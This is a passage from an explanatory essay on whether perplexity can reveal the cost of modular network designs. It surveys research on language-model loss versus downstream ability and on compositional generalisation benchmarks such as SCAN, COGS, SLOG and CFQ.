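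Researchers call the general problem underspecification, in which several models fit the same data equally well but disagree elsewhere. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) points out that the standard practice of training a single model hides the problem, because there is no second model to compare it with. Its method instead trains several models on one dataset and pushes each to rely on different features. Comparing one modular network with one ordinary network is therefore probably not enough to test modularity, since two runs of the same modular method could also differ on the red ball, and their perplexities would not show this.

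Language models have the same problem. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) gave an early demonstration with artificial text in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*. They generated sentences from a random grammar, so they could calculate the lowest loss any model could reach, 3.196. They then trained transformers with 235 million parameters to fill in hidden words. They trained one in the ordinary way and gave another an additional objective, designed to make it less useful for other tasks without changing its loss. Finally, they tested how well a simple classifier trained on each network's internal activity could identify parts of a sentence's grammatical structure.

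| Model | Loss on hidden words | Accuracy on task A, % | Accuracy on task B, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9 | 49.2 |
| Training meant to spoil other tasks | 3.206 | 83.1 | 42.3 |
| Lookup table of the true probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2 | 39.7 |

The last row represents a perfect predictor rather than a trained network. Liu and colleagues gave the classifier the exact probabilities of the hidden words, which such a predictor would output. This predictor had the best possible loss but the worst accuracy. The two trained networks differed in loss by 0.002 nats, about the same as in the dilution example.

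The second network is an artificial case, but Liu and colleagues also found differences in networks that nobody had deliberately made worse. Accuracy kept rising during training after the loss had stopped falling, and larger models were 2 to 7 percentage points more accurate, depending on the dataset, than smaller ones with almost the same loss.

Their explanation is that training is more likely to reach some solutions than others, even when the loss is equal. Standard training updates the weights using small random batches of data, which adds noise. They proved that, under certain assumptions, this noise pushes a network towards flat solutions, where small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss. On a third task, the sabotaged network was more than twice as far from flat as the ordinary one, and its accuracy was 5.5 points lower.

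Liu and colleagues worked out one case completely. The training sentences are strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and one bracket is hidden. A network can find the hidden bracket with two units that count, since a surplus of visible closing brackets means that an opening one is missing. It can also fit the same answers with many units that have random weights, which is essentially memorisation. Both solutions have zero loss. The new task is to give the difference between the two counts for any string of brackets, including unbalanced ones that never occur in training. Liu and colleagues proved that the flattest solution contains the counting features, and that after fitting a new output layer to *n* examples it solves the new task exactly with probability at least 1 − 2⁻ⁿ.

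Modular training penalises connections, which changes which of many networks with similar loss training arrives at. The resulting network could be closer to the counting solution or to the memorising one. In the bracket example, the solution that generalises needs only two units, so it is easy to imagine the penalty favouring it. But that example is very small, and most of the other experiments tested the networks on sentences from the same source as the training text.

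### A model that predicts Basque but can't follow a pattern

Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025) ran larger experiments with real text in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation*. They continued training existing language models, which had been trained mostly on English, on Basque, Arabic or Indonesian. In one version of each experiment all the new text was in the target language, and in the other 20% of it was in English.

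They measured perplexity on held-out text in the target language and accuracy on multiple-choice questions in that language. They also built a test of whether a model can infer a rule from a few examples, without instructions. A typical prompt contains "85, 24, 63: 85", two similar lines and then a new list. The model has to infer that the answer is the largest number. Other versions ask for the smallest number, the only even number or the letter that comes first in the alphabet.

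| Model and language | Perplexity: with / without English | Questions correct, %: with / without | Pattern test, %: with / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, Basque | 3.35 / 3.58 | 34.1 / 28.9 | 43.4 / 20.1 |
| Llama 2 13B, Basque | 2.82 / 2.79 | 42.5 / 35.2 | 47.8 / 29.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Basque | 1.73 / 1.82 | 55.8 / 54.8 | 42.0 / 41.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B, Basque | 1.52 / 1.48 | 49.4 / 46.0 | 50.2 / 43.6 |
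| Llama 2 7B, Arabic | 2.09 / 2.12 | 34.3 / 32.7 | 32.6 / 23.8 |
| Llama 2 7B, Indonesian | 3.25 / 3.05 | 30.8 / 26.9 | 30.8 / 27.3 |

Each version has the lower perplexity in three of the six cases, but the version with English does better in every comparison on the other two measures. Elhady and colleagues describe the perplexities as similar, though the gap of about 0.07 nats in the first row is a little large for that description. The second row is better evidence because the model without English predicts Basque slightly better, yet scores 7 points lower on the questions and 18 points lower on the pattern test.

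In the 7-billion-parameter Basque model without English, accuracy on the pattern test fell almost to zero within the first few training steps, then recovered slowly and incompletely. Its weights also moved much further from their starting values than those of the version with English. Perplexity on Basque text fell along nearly the same curve in both versions, and accuracy on the Basque questions didn't clearly differ between them until about step 3,000 of 10,000.

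Elhady and colleagues then computed perplexity on the answer labels of the multiple-choice questions. Without English, this perplexity rose sharply in the first few steps, as performance on the pattern test collapsed. Perplexity on the answer labels therefore revealed the damage sooner than accuracy on the same questions did. That makes sense because a model's probability for the correct answer can fall a long way before its first choice changes.

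The two versions differed in their training data but not in modularity, so the experiment is not direct evidence about modular circuits. Following a pattern in a prompt is also a broader ability than combining two known concepts. But the experiment shows that a network can lose a useful general ability while its perplexity on familiar text improves normally.

### More experts, lower loss, worse mathematics

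The evidence closest to modular architectures comes from mixtures of experts. In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) trained a family of these models on the same 125 billion tokens, about a quarter of which were mathematics. They varied the number of experts in each layer from 8 to 256, the number active for each token from 2 to 16, and the width of the network. Adding experts without activating more of them gives a model more parameters but barely changes its computation per token.

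More experts steadily lowered the loss on both training text and held-out text. Performance improved along with the loss on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage. Performance on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, improved only up to a point. Adding experts beyond that point, with the width and the number of active experts fixed, lowered the pretraining loss further but made GSM8K performance worse. The same happened on GSM-Plus, a harder variant.

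Nakamura and colleagues also measured the models' loss on the tokens of the correct answers. It showed the same pattern, rising as accuracy fell, so the scoring method doesn't explain the result. Similar problems in the training text don't explain it either. When the researchers removed the GSM8K training problems and the synthetic problems derived from them, scores fell but the pattern remained. They also found it in a separate set of models trained mainly on Python, using two tests of writing short programs.

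They also tried two standard ways of improving a trained model's reasoning. In the first, reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems and training rewards the attempts that succeed. In the second, the model generates 128 answers to each problem and the most common one is used as its final answer. Both raised scores, but models with too many experts still did worse than models with fewer. As the number of generated answers grew, this decline shrank in models with eight experts active but became steeper in models with two active.

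Nakamura and colleagues explain the pattern by two quantities that the pretraining loss does not capture. One is active compute, the amount of computation the model performs on each token. Among models with equal training loss, those with more active experts were better at mathematics. The other is the number of training tokens per parameter, including inactive parameters. Accuracy on mathematics peaked at around 20 tokens per parameter, or about 6 billion parameters for 125 billion tokens. In models with many more experts than this, each expert is trained on too little text to learn a procedure well, but the additional parameters can still store facts, which would explain why accuracy on trivia continued to improve.

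The explanation is plausible, but it depends on the amount of training data. The researchers say that models with more experts might do better with a larger training set, even on reasoning. They trained one model on 1 trillion tokens, and its GSM8K score rose only from 31.8% to 36.3%, while its TriviaQA score rose from 27.9% to 53.5%. They attribute the small GSM8K gain to a shortage of good mathematical text in the larger collection. Because they extended only one configuration, we can't tell from this run whether the best number of experts changes with more data.

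The experiment varied the number of experts but did not vary or measure how modular the models were, so its results don't show that modular networks reason badly. Experts in a standard mixture often specialise in things like punctuation, so adding more of them needn't produce a better division of labour. Adding experts also changes the total number of parameters and the amount of data each expert receives, and the researchers' explanation relies on those changes. It would imply no difference between two models with the same design and training data, so it can't account for EMO doing slightly worse on generated answers.

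GSM8K is not a clean test of new combinations either. Its problems require several steps, but the dataset doesn't ensure that each step is familiar and each sequence of steps is new. A model might fail because it is bad at arithmetic, or succeed because it has seen a problem with the same structure. The narrower result that matters for modularity is that, among models trained on identical data, a change to the architecture improved the pretraining loss but made multi-step reasoning worse. A researcher who looked only at the loss would have chosen the worse model for mathematics.

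### How well loss predicts other abilities

There is also good evidence that perplexity is a useful guide to performance on other tasks. Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, trained mixtures of experts with 0% to 98% of the experts inactive for each token. They compared each model's pretraining loss with its error on tests of language understanding, common sense, world knowledge and reading comprehension, with a few solved examples in the prompt. For most tests, models with the same loss had about the same error, whatever share of their experts was inactive.

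Reading comprehension was the exception. On SQuAD, where the model answers questions about a passage, and CoQA, where the questions form a conversation, models with more active parameters did better than sparser models with the same loss. Abnar and colleagues suggest that the sparser models do too little computation on each token for tasks that require working through the input. This resembles Nakamura's explanation for mathematics. In both sets of results, loss also predicted performance on HellaSwag well.

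Abnar and colleagues disagree somewhat with Nakamura and colleagues about whether more computation at the time of use can help. Abnar and colleagues tested existing models on GSM8K and controlled how much working the models wrote out before answering. A mixture of experts gained more accuracy per additional word than they expected from ordinary models with a similar number of active parameters, which they took as a sign that longer reasoning might close the gap. However, they tested only one mixture of experts. Nakamura and colleagues generated 128 answers and took a vote, which is different from making one answer longer, so both findings could be right.

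*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes a stronger claim for loss, from 2025 work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues. They found that models trained on the same data have the same abilities when they have the same loss, even if their size, architecture or training settings differ. If this held without exception, a modular network and an ordinary one with the same training data and equal perplexity would be equally capable, and reporting perplexity would be enough.

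The Basque experiment is compatible with this claim, because the two versions had different training data. The mathematics results are harder to reconcile with it, since all the models in the main experiment learned from the same 125 billion tokens. Other exceptions come from changes that have nothing to do with experts:

- *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) compares a model with 64 wide layers to one with 256 layers half as wide, which gives the layers about the same total number of weights. The shallower model had a clearly lower training loss but did slightly worse on other tasks.
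- *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) varies a setting that keeps weights small during training. The value that gave the lowest pretraining loss did not always give the best accuracy after the models had learned to write out their reasoning.
- *Beyond Perplexity* (2026) examines low-rank training, which restricts a network's weights to save memory. A method called Fira had the lowest perplexity at every model size, but another, CoLA, led on several kinds of task at two of those sizes without being among the best two on perplexity.

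The low-rank comparison most resembles a comparison of modular and ordinary networks, because each method constrains the weights differently. Across 90 saved models, predictions from perplexity alone had a correlation of about 0.87 with performance on other tasks, which suggests that perplexity accounts for about three quarters of the variation (0.87 squared). Adding eight measurements of the networks' internal structure raised the correlation to about 0.9. But models that range from poor to good will produce a high correlation even if perplexity is bad at ranking two similar ones, and a researcher who wants to know how much modularity harms generalisation is usually comparing two similar models.

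Measuring accuracy instead has a drawback too, since the results can be noisier. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) tested models with 153 million to 1.5 billion parameters on eight common benchmarks and found that the results varied much more than the loss. Where the benchmarks showed a clear optimum for the batch size (the amount of text used in each update), it was close to the one that gave the lowest loss. *Small-Scale Experiments* cites an estimate that as few as 39% of tasks improve predictably with scale. Some apparent exceptions to the link between loss and ability are therefore probably noise, particularly the slight ones in small models.

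Loss on familiar text generally seems to be a good measure of how much a model has learned, but a poor way to tell which of two similar models reasons better. None of these studies separates novel combinations from familiar ones, so a model could fail badly on new combinations even if loss closely tracks average benchmark scores. The benchmark average may dilute that failure just as perplexity does.

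### Perplexity on unfamiliar text

An obvious response is to measure perplexity on text from other sources. This takes little effort, needs no new questions, and detects some things that ordinary perplexity misses. Lu and Liu (2026) did this in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, a study of distillation, where a new model learns partly from the probabilities that an existing model, the teacher, gives to each possible next token. They measured perplexity on held-out web pages from the training source and on 11 other collections, including news, legal judgments, computer code and mathematics. They also measured accuracy on 15 benchmarks.

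The three measures did not always move together. When a model with 1.7 billion parameters learned from a teacher with 0.7 billion, its perplexity on the familiar source was 0.3% worse than that of the same model trained without a teacher, but its perplexity on the other sources was 1.6% better on average and its benchmark accuracy was 0.7% better. Anyone who checked only the familiar source would have concluded that the teacher did slight harm. With an 8-billion-parameter model and the same teacher, perplexity was 3.2% worse on the familiar source and 1.4% better elsewhere, but accuracy was 0.3% worse, which could easily be noise.

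Text from another source also differs in too many ways at once. A legal judgment has unfamiliar words, facts and style, and any of these can raise a model's loss. If a modular network did worse than an ordinary one on legal text, the cause might be a weaker vocabulary rather than how it combines concepts. But much of the text in a new collection may consist of familiar phrases. Lu and Liu trained on educational web pages, and one of their 11 other collections, C4, also consists of web pages.

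Dilution is also still a problem. Suppose 1% of the tokens in the new collection depend on novel combinations, ten times the share in the earlier example. If the loss on those tokens again rises from 0.5 to 3.0 nats, the average loss rises by 0.025 nats. A difference in vocabulary that adds 0.05 nats per token would raise the average by twice as much and affect every sentence.

Perplexity also does not measure how errors build up over a worked solution, because the model predicts each token after seeing the correct text up to that point. If the model would have made a mistake in the second step, it sees the correct second step anyway when it predicts the third. In real use, it would have to continue from its own mistake. Perplexity can still reveal a weakness in the individual steps, as the loss on GSM8K answers did.

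Loss is more informative when the pairing is the only new thing in the test text and the test scores only the word that depends on it. For the red ball, the test would compare captions that combine "red" and "ball", two familiar words that never occurred together in training, with similar captions for familiar objects. If the modular network in the dilution example has a loss of 0.5 nats on "red" in the familiar captions and 3.0 in the new ones, the difference is 2.5 nats, a thousand times the change in its average loss on ordinary text.

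## The benchmarks of new combinations

To measure how a network handles new combinations, a researcher has to know which combinations it has already seen. That is nearly impossible with ordinary text, so the designers of most benchmarks write a small grammar and generate every example from it with a program. The program records which primitives went into each example and how they fit together. The designers put every primitive into the training set but reserve chosen combinations for the test. They usually include test examples of familiar combinations as well, so that they can measure the generalisation gap between familiar and new ones.

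Test inputs can be new in several ways:

- A new pairing puts a familiar word in a familiar pattern where it never appeared in training, like the red ball.
- Greater length means that the correct output has more steps than any output in training.
- Deeper nesting puts a phrase inside another of the same kind more times than in training, as in "the ball in the bottle on the table on the floor" after examples that stop at the table.
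- Substitution replaces a word with a synonym, and the network's output should stay the same.

Modularity could easily help with one kind of new combination and not another. A part that handles "red" would help with a new pairing such as "red ball", but not with a sentence that has more clauses than any the network has processed. The longer sentence requires the network to apply the same step again, and separating the steps doesn't ensure that it can.

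### Commands and actions

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, a benchmark in which a network translates commands into sequences of actions. For "jump around right", the correct output is a right turn and a jump, repeated four times. The grammar has 13 words and 6 actions and produces 20,910 commands. Lake and Baroni tested 180 designs of recurrent network, a type that reads one word at a time, on several splits of the commands into training and test sets.

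| Test commands | What is new | Best accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | Nothing in particular | 99.8 |
| Commands that need 24 to 48 actions, after training on up to 22 | Length | 20.8 |
| "Turn left" inside longer commands, after training on it alone | Pairing | 90.3 |
| "Jump" inside longer commands, after training on it alone | Pairing | 1.2 |

The random test uses new commands made of parts that appear in training. "Jump opposite right after walk around right thrice" may be missing from the training set, but each half occurs there many times in other commands. One network reached about 93% accuracy after training on only 4% of the commands.

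The last two rows use the same rule for withholding commands but have opposite results. In training, the words "turn left" appeared only on their own, but the action of turning left appeared constantly because commands like "walk left" also require it. The jumping action appeared only as the answer to the single word "jump", so nothing in the training data indicated that jumping is the same kind of thing as running. Lake and Baroni found that their network represented "run" and "look" similarly (a cosine of 0.73, where 1 means the same direction), while the nearest neighbour of "jump" had a cosine of only 0.15. When they added 8 longer commands with "jump" to the training set, accuracy on the remaining "jump" commands rose to 38.3%, and with 32 it reached 88.4%.

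It is debatable whether a network that has seen only the training data should treat "jump" like the other verbs, though a person probably would. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalisation.

Even the network that did well on "turn left" behaved strangely. It could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left". On the length test, networks made some errors because they stopped too early. When Lake and Baroni forced the output to have the right length, the best result rose from 20.8% to 60.2%, but stopping early can't explain the many errors that remained.

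Later designs did much better on the "jump" test. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) reports a substantial improvement from a network that processes syntax and semantics separately. A 2020 network by Gordon and colleagues solved all the SCAN tests that withhold a single word. Its design guarantees that swapping two verbs in the command swaps the matching actions in the output. Progress on the length test was much slower.

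Researchers still use commands of this kind to study small networks. An and Du (2026), in *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*, trained small transformers on a similar language and tested them on commands with 5 to 12 primitives. They also cite a 2023 system combining neural networks with symbolic rules that scores perfectly on compositional benchmarks. SCAN's difficulty therefore depends heavily on what a designer builds in. A modular network that learned to treat all verbs alike without such help would be more interesting than another perfect score that relied on it.

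### Sentences and their meanings

SCAN covers a tiny part of English. COGS, which Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, introduced, has more natural sentences, and the network must turn each one into a logical form, a formula that states who did what to whom. "A hedgehog ate the cake" becomes

*cake(x₄); hedgehog(x₁) AND eat.agent(x₂, x₁) AND eat.theme(x₂, x₄).

Each number is a word's position in the sentence, counting from zero. The star marks "the", the agent is whoever does the eating, and the theme is whatever gets eaten.

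The training set has 24,155 examples, and the test covers 21 kinds of novel combination with 1,000 sentences each. Eighteen of these are lexical: a familiar word appears in a familiar sentence pattern, but the two never occurred together in training. For example, the word "hedgehog" appears only as a subject in training and as an object in the test, or a verb seen only in the passive appears in the active. The other three kinds are structural, meaning that the sentence pattern itself is new. In one, phrases such as "on the plate" describe only objects in training ("Noah ate the cake on the plate") but describe subjects in the test ("The cake on the table burned"). The other two nest phrases or clauses 3 to 12 levels deep, compared with at most 2 in training.

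Kim and Linzen trained a transformer and two recurrent networks from scratch. All three got 96 to 99% of familiar sentences right, but only 16 to 35% of the new ones. Their accuracy on the structural cases was zero or close to it. A transformer with five times as many parameters was no better. Raising the number of examples of each withheld word from 1 to 100 helped only on the lexical cases.

The total score does not show this division. A network that solved every lexical case and failed every structural one would score 18/21, or about 86%, and could appear to have nearly mastered the task. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) makes the related point that the lexical cases amount to filling fixed templates. *ReCOGS* (2023) shows that incidental details of the formula's format also have a large effect on scores.

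Scores on the novel sentences also varied with the random starting point, with a standard deviation of 6 to 8 percentage points across otherwise identical runs. A single modular network and a single ordinary one could therefore easily differ by that much even if modularity had no effect.

SLOG (Li et al., 2023) extends COGS with 17 structural cases. *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules* (Wei, 2026) and *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* (Wei, 2026) together report scores for several systems. The table shows a transformer trained from scratch; T5, a transformer already trained on a large amount of text; AM-Parser, which combines a neural network with hand-written rules; and the better of Wei's own systems.

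| Accuracy, % | Transformer from scratch | T5 | AM-Parser | Wei, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrases nested 3 deep | 98.7 | 93.1 | 100.0 | 99.1 |
| Phrases nested 5 to 12 deep | 13.1 | 16.6 | 100.0 | 97.8 |
| Phrase that describes the subject | 0.0 | 0.8 | 57.6 | 94.5 |
| All 17 cases | 27.1 | 40.6 | 70.8 | 90.7 |

The first two rows show why a benchmark should test more than one depth of nesting. T5 can handle one level beyond its training examples, so a benchmark that stopped at three levels would suggest that T5 had learned to nest phrases in general.

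The best SLOG result here, 90.7%, comes from Wei's July system, which combines a neural network with a fixed procedure. A pretrained language model processes the sentence, and a small trained layer gives each word one of 26 types. The type determines what the word combines with and on which side. A transitive verb, for example, needs an object on its right and a subject on its left. The fixed procedure then joins neighbouring types and produces the formula. Four of the 26 types exist only to cover the relative clauses and questions that SLOG added, so the designer knew about the test structures and supplied part of the solution.

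An earlier version learned the combining step from data and scored 67.3%, although its training targets still came from a hand-designed grammar. It scored 41.4% on the 1,000 questions that contain a descriptive phrase or clause. Wei divided these questions into ten grammatical patterns and found that the system got every question right in six patterns and every question wrong in the other four. It could answer "Who cleaned a cake beside a car?", where the verb keeps its usual object, but failed whenever the question was about the object of an active verb. Two networks could therefore have the same average and succeed on completely different combinations.

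What SLOG withholds from training is not entirely clear. Wei writes that SLOG uses the COGS training set and that this set contains no relative clauses, but gives its size as 32,755 examples and elsewhere describes relative clauses in the training sentences. If the training set had no relative clauses at all, the test would not follow the usual design, because the network would never have seen one of the primitives.

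### Questions and compound divergence

SCAN and COGS withhold combinations that their designers chose by hand. Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, gave a formula for how much the combinations in two sets differ, and used it to split their data into training and test sets. Their dataset, CFQ, has 239,357 English questions, mostly about films and the people who make them. The network must translate each question into a database query. For "Was M0 a screenwriter", where M0 stands for a name, the correct output is `select count(*) where {M0 a ns:film.writer}`.

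The primitives (which Keysers and colleagues call atoms) are the 443 rules that generate the questions and queries. A compound is a set of rules connected in a particular way within one example. Suppose compound *k* makes up a share *p*ₖ of the compounds in the training set and *q*ₖ of those in the test set. The compound divergence is

D_C = 1 − Σ *p*ₖ^0.1 *q*ₖ^0.9.

If every compound is equally common in both sets, each term equals *p*ₖ, the terms add up to 1, and the divergence is 0. If no test compound occurs in training, every term is 0 and the divergence is 1. The divergence of the primitives has the same form, but both exponents are 0.5:

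D_A = 1 − Σ *p*ₖ^0.5 *q*ₖ^0.5, where *p*ₖ and *q*ₖ are now the shares of primitive *k*.

The exponents determine how much rarity in training raises the divergence. Suppose two compounds each make up 50% of the test set but only 5% of the training set. With exponents of 0.1 and 0.9, the divergence is 1 − 0.1^0.1, or about 0.21, so these compounds count as mostly familiar. With equal exponents, it would be 1 − 0.1^0.5, or about 0.68. Keysers and colleagues wanted the compound measure to depend mainly on whether the network has seen a compound at all, and the primitive measure to detect any mismatch in frequency.

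The red-ball grid is an extreme example. Each colour and each shape appears in a third of the six training pictures and a third of the three test pictures, so the divergence of the primitives is 0. No colour-shape pair in the test appears in training, so the compound divergence is 1.

Real questions contain many overlapping compounds, so a perfect split like that is usually impossible. Keysers and colleagues use a program that starts with empty training and test sets and adds questions to them in turn, each time choosing the question that keeps both divergences closest to their targets. It can also remove questions to correct bad early choices. They kept the primitive divergence at or below 0.02 and raised the compound divergence as far as they could, to about 0.7. The program makes some choices at random, so it can produce several splits that are about equally hard.

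In 2019, three standard networks trained from scratch on about 96,000 questions got 97 to 99% right on a random split but only 15 to 19% on the splits with maximum compound divergence. On SCAN, their accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 6% or less on splits made in the same way. Accuracy fell steadily as compound divergence rose, and divergence accounted for 81 to 88% of the variation in accuracy between splits, compared with 11 to 22% for differences in length. *Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing* (2020) found the same relationship in networks designed for new combinations, and pretraining on ordinary text did not remove it.

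The method does not separate the kinds of novelty as cleanly as a hand-made split. The training queries were on average 16 to 27% shorter than the test queries, so some of the difficulty may come from length. Kim and Linzen also object that these splits may not correspond to any principled difference in language, whereas every withheld combination in COGS occurs exactly zero times in training. I think both approaches have a use, but only

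 the hand-made splits show which ability failed, while compound divergence gives a better measure of how hard a test is overall.

### What more data fixed

Poor scores on CFQ might mean that 96,000 questions are too few. Tsarkov, Tihon and colleagues (2020) tested this in *\*-CFQ* by generating datasets up to 41 times the size of CFQ. They trained transformers of the same size for the same number of steps, so only the data changed.

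More data helped with new combinations. On random splits, the error rate stopped falling at around 100,000 to 300,000 questions. On splits with high compound divergence, it was still falling at nearly 900,000, the largest number tested. Improvement also started later on these splits, after a slow initial phase that lasted longer the more the combinations differed from those in training.

But the gap did not close. Even a moderate compound divergence of 0.2 led to about ten times as many errors as a random split, at the largest training sizes as well as the smaller ones. The model size was fixed, however, and a larger network that trained for longer might have made better use of the additional questions. Tsarkov and colleagues suspect that the fixed size is also the main reason why errors levelled off on random splits.

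They then made the language itself larger, using random splits. One version had 187 more rules for individual words and names and 4 more for building sentences. Another had 2 more rules for words and 15 more for building sentences. The second version caused considerably more errors, even though the first can produce far more questions. Adding both sets of rules to the basic language roughly tripled the error rate at which the networks levelled off. As on COGS, the networks did better on new words in old patterns than on new patterns.

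Adding training questions from a related, larger language reduced errors when the network had only 10,000 questions like those in the test. When it had 100,000, adding a much larger number of related questions increased errors, because the test-like questions became a small share of the training data. Repeating the test-like questions until they made up half of the training data mostly removed this harm, but the related questions still gave only a limited benefit.

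The result of comparing modular and ordinary networks could therefore depend on the size of the training set. A modular network might outperform an ordinary one at 10,000 examples but have no advantage at 900,000, or it might need more data before its parts become useful. A test at one size would not distinguish these cases.

### Strings and grids

In *Compositionality decomposed*, Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019) designed PCFG SET to test several abilities separately. It uses a simpler task, in which a network applies operations to strings of letters. "Repeat A B" gives A B A B, and "reverse repeat A B" gives B A B A. The letters have no meaning, so the network can't use knowledge of the world to guess the answer.

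An and Du summarise the framework behind it as dividing compositionality into five aspects. Three correspond to new pairings, longer inputs and synonyms. The fourth is whether a network works out the smaller parts of an expression before the whole, and the fifth is whether it applies a rule to cases that should be exceptions. Separate scores for these aspects could show that modularity helps with new pairings but hurts with longer inputs, which a single average would hide. The synonym test is particularly relevant to reuse, because a network that uses separate parts to handle two names for the same operation has learned that operation twice.

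SRAVEN is a symbolic version of Raven's matrices, a type of puzzle from intelligence tests, and its primitives are rules rather than words. The network has to fill in the missing last cell of a grid. If the rows are 1 2 3, 4 5 6 and 7 8 with a gap, the rule is to add one and the answer is 9. Harder puzzles have several features in each cell, and each feature follows its own rule.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Mixture-of-Experts for Compositional Generalization*, used SRAVEN puzzles with three-by-three grids and eight possible rules, and withheld a quarter of the rule combinations from training. They made the task harder by increasing the number of rules in a puzzle, to study how many experts a mixture of experts should activate. SRAVEN suits questions about modularity because the researcher knows the rules and can check whether each one has its own part of the network.

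### Tests for language models that already exist

All these benchmarks work best with small networks trained from scratch, because the researcher then controls every training example and can be sure that a withheld combination is new. Small networks also take little compute to train. Kim and Linzen's networks had about 10 million parameters, so a researcher can train networks of that size many times and use methods that need a lot of compute, such as weight sparsity.

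Withholding a combination from a benchmark's training set does not ensure that it is new to a pretrained language model. COGS may withhold "hedgehog" as an object, but a model pretrained on a large part of the web has been trained on sentences about people feeding, photographing and rescuing hedgehogs. Its pretraining data may also include the benchmark itself. A good score could therefore come from memorization, and researchers usually can't tell whether it does.

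Skill-Mix deals with this by making the number of possible combinations very large. The model has to write a short text on a given topic that uses *k* named skills, for example a paragraph about gardening that contains a metaphor and a red herring. A list of 100 skills contains about 3.9 million different sets of four, before counting topics, so the skills in most sets are unlikely to appear together under those names in any training text. The argument that the combinations are new is statistical, because Skill-Mix doesn't withhold particular ones from training.

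The drawback is that a text has no single correct answer. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4 grade the texts, and recorded how often a text earned full marks, how often it showed all the skills, and what share of them it showed. Mixtral, an open mixture of experts, got full marks with two skills but never with three in its normal configuration. A grader can be wrong. It can also give higher scores to a certain style, which matters if modular training changes how a model writes.

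*Do Large Language Models Have Compositional Ability?* (Xu, Shi and Liang, 2024) uses invented tasks with unusual notation. In one, an asterisk means "write the next word in capitals" and brackets mean "swap the two words". The model sees examples of each operation separately and then must apply both, turning "( * bell * ford )" into "FORD BELL". The paper also includes a control in which the prompt contains examples of the combined task.

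| Llama 2 70B, accuracy, % | First task alone | Second task alone | Combined, after separate examples | Combined, after combined examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalise a word; add one to a number | 99 | 100 | 97 | 100 |
| Capitalise words; swap them | 100 | 100 | 37 | 100 |
| Find a remainder; add two numbers and one | 43 | 90 | 1 | 12 |

The model combined two operations almost perfectly when each applied to a different part of the input, but usually failed when both applied to the same words. The control makes the second row convincing, because the model could do the combined task when given examples of it. The third row is weak evidence, because the model could hardly do that task even with combined examples, so its failure may have little to do with new combinations. These models are from 2023, and current ones would probably do much better, but the control is still worth copying.

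### Why high scores don't settle the question

Current systems do very well on some tests of unfamiliar problems. In ARC-AGI-2's coloured-grid puzzles, the solver must work out a rule from a few examples and apply it to a new grid. Many of the puzzles combine several rules. In *GPT-5.6 Series* (July 2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, gives OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a score of 92.5%.

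This is good evidence that a large model can solve problems that need new combinations of ideas, and the early SCAN and COGS results don't show that neural networks can't. But it is almost no evidence about modularity. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-5.6 Sol was trained on, so outsiders can't tell which combinations were new to it. More importantly, it has no modular twin (a matched model trained to be modular), so its score can't show whether modularity has a cost.

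It would also be a problem if both twins in a pair scored above 90%, because there would be little room for a difference between them. A benchmark on which ordinary networks get about half of the novel combinations right is more useful for this comparison than one they have nearly solved or can't do at all. Designers can adjust the difficulty of CFQ through compound divergence, of SRAVEN through the number of rules, and of Skill-Mix through the number of skills.

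| Benchmark | Task | What is new in the test | Results | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN | Commands to actions | Pairings; length | 2017: 99.8% on a random split, 1.2% on "jump", 20.8% on length; later designs solved "jump" | Small networks trained from scratch |
| COGS | Sentences to logical forms | Mostly pairings; some nesting | 2020: 96–99% on familiar sentences, 16–35% on novel ones | Small networks trained from scratch |
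| SLOG | Sentences to logical forms | Sentence structures; nesting | 27.1% for a transformer from scratch; 90.7% in 2026 with fixed rules | Small networks trained from scratch |
| CFQ | Questions to database queries | Combinations of rules, by compound divergence | 2019: 97–99% on a random split, 15–19% at maximum divergence | Small networks trained from scratch, at several data sizes |
| PCFG SET | Operations on strings | Pairings; length; synonyms | Separate scores for each ability | Small networks trained from scratch |
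| SRAVEN | Grids that follow hidden rules | Combinations of rules | Depend on the number of rules | Small networks trained from scratch |
| Skill-Mix | Short texts that show *k* skills | Sets of skills, probably unseen | Mixtral: full marks at *k* = 2, none at *k* = 3 | Pretrained language models |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Puzzles with coloured grids | Whole puzzles; training data unknown | 2026: 92.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol | Frontier systems, but not for measuring modularity cost |

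## When a test of new combinations misleads

A network can pass a test of new combinations without combining concepts, or fail it for reasons unrelated to combining them. Either error can distort a measurement of modularity cost, because it may affect modular networks more or less than ordinary ones.

### Different steps, same result

Most test designers call a combination novel if that exact sequence of primitives never occurred in training. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, argue that this definition counts many combinations as novel when they are not, because different sequences of functions can produce the same overall mapping from inputs to outputs. They call this property composition equivalence.

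Their example uses three functions on strings of letters. Filter keeps only the vowels, mode returns the most frequent letter, and sort puts the letters in alphabetical order. Two ways of ordering them give the same result for "banana":

- Filter, mode, sort: "banana" becomes "aaa", then "a", then "a".
- Mode, sort, filter: "banana" becomes "a", then "a", then "a".

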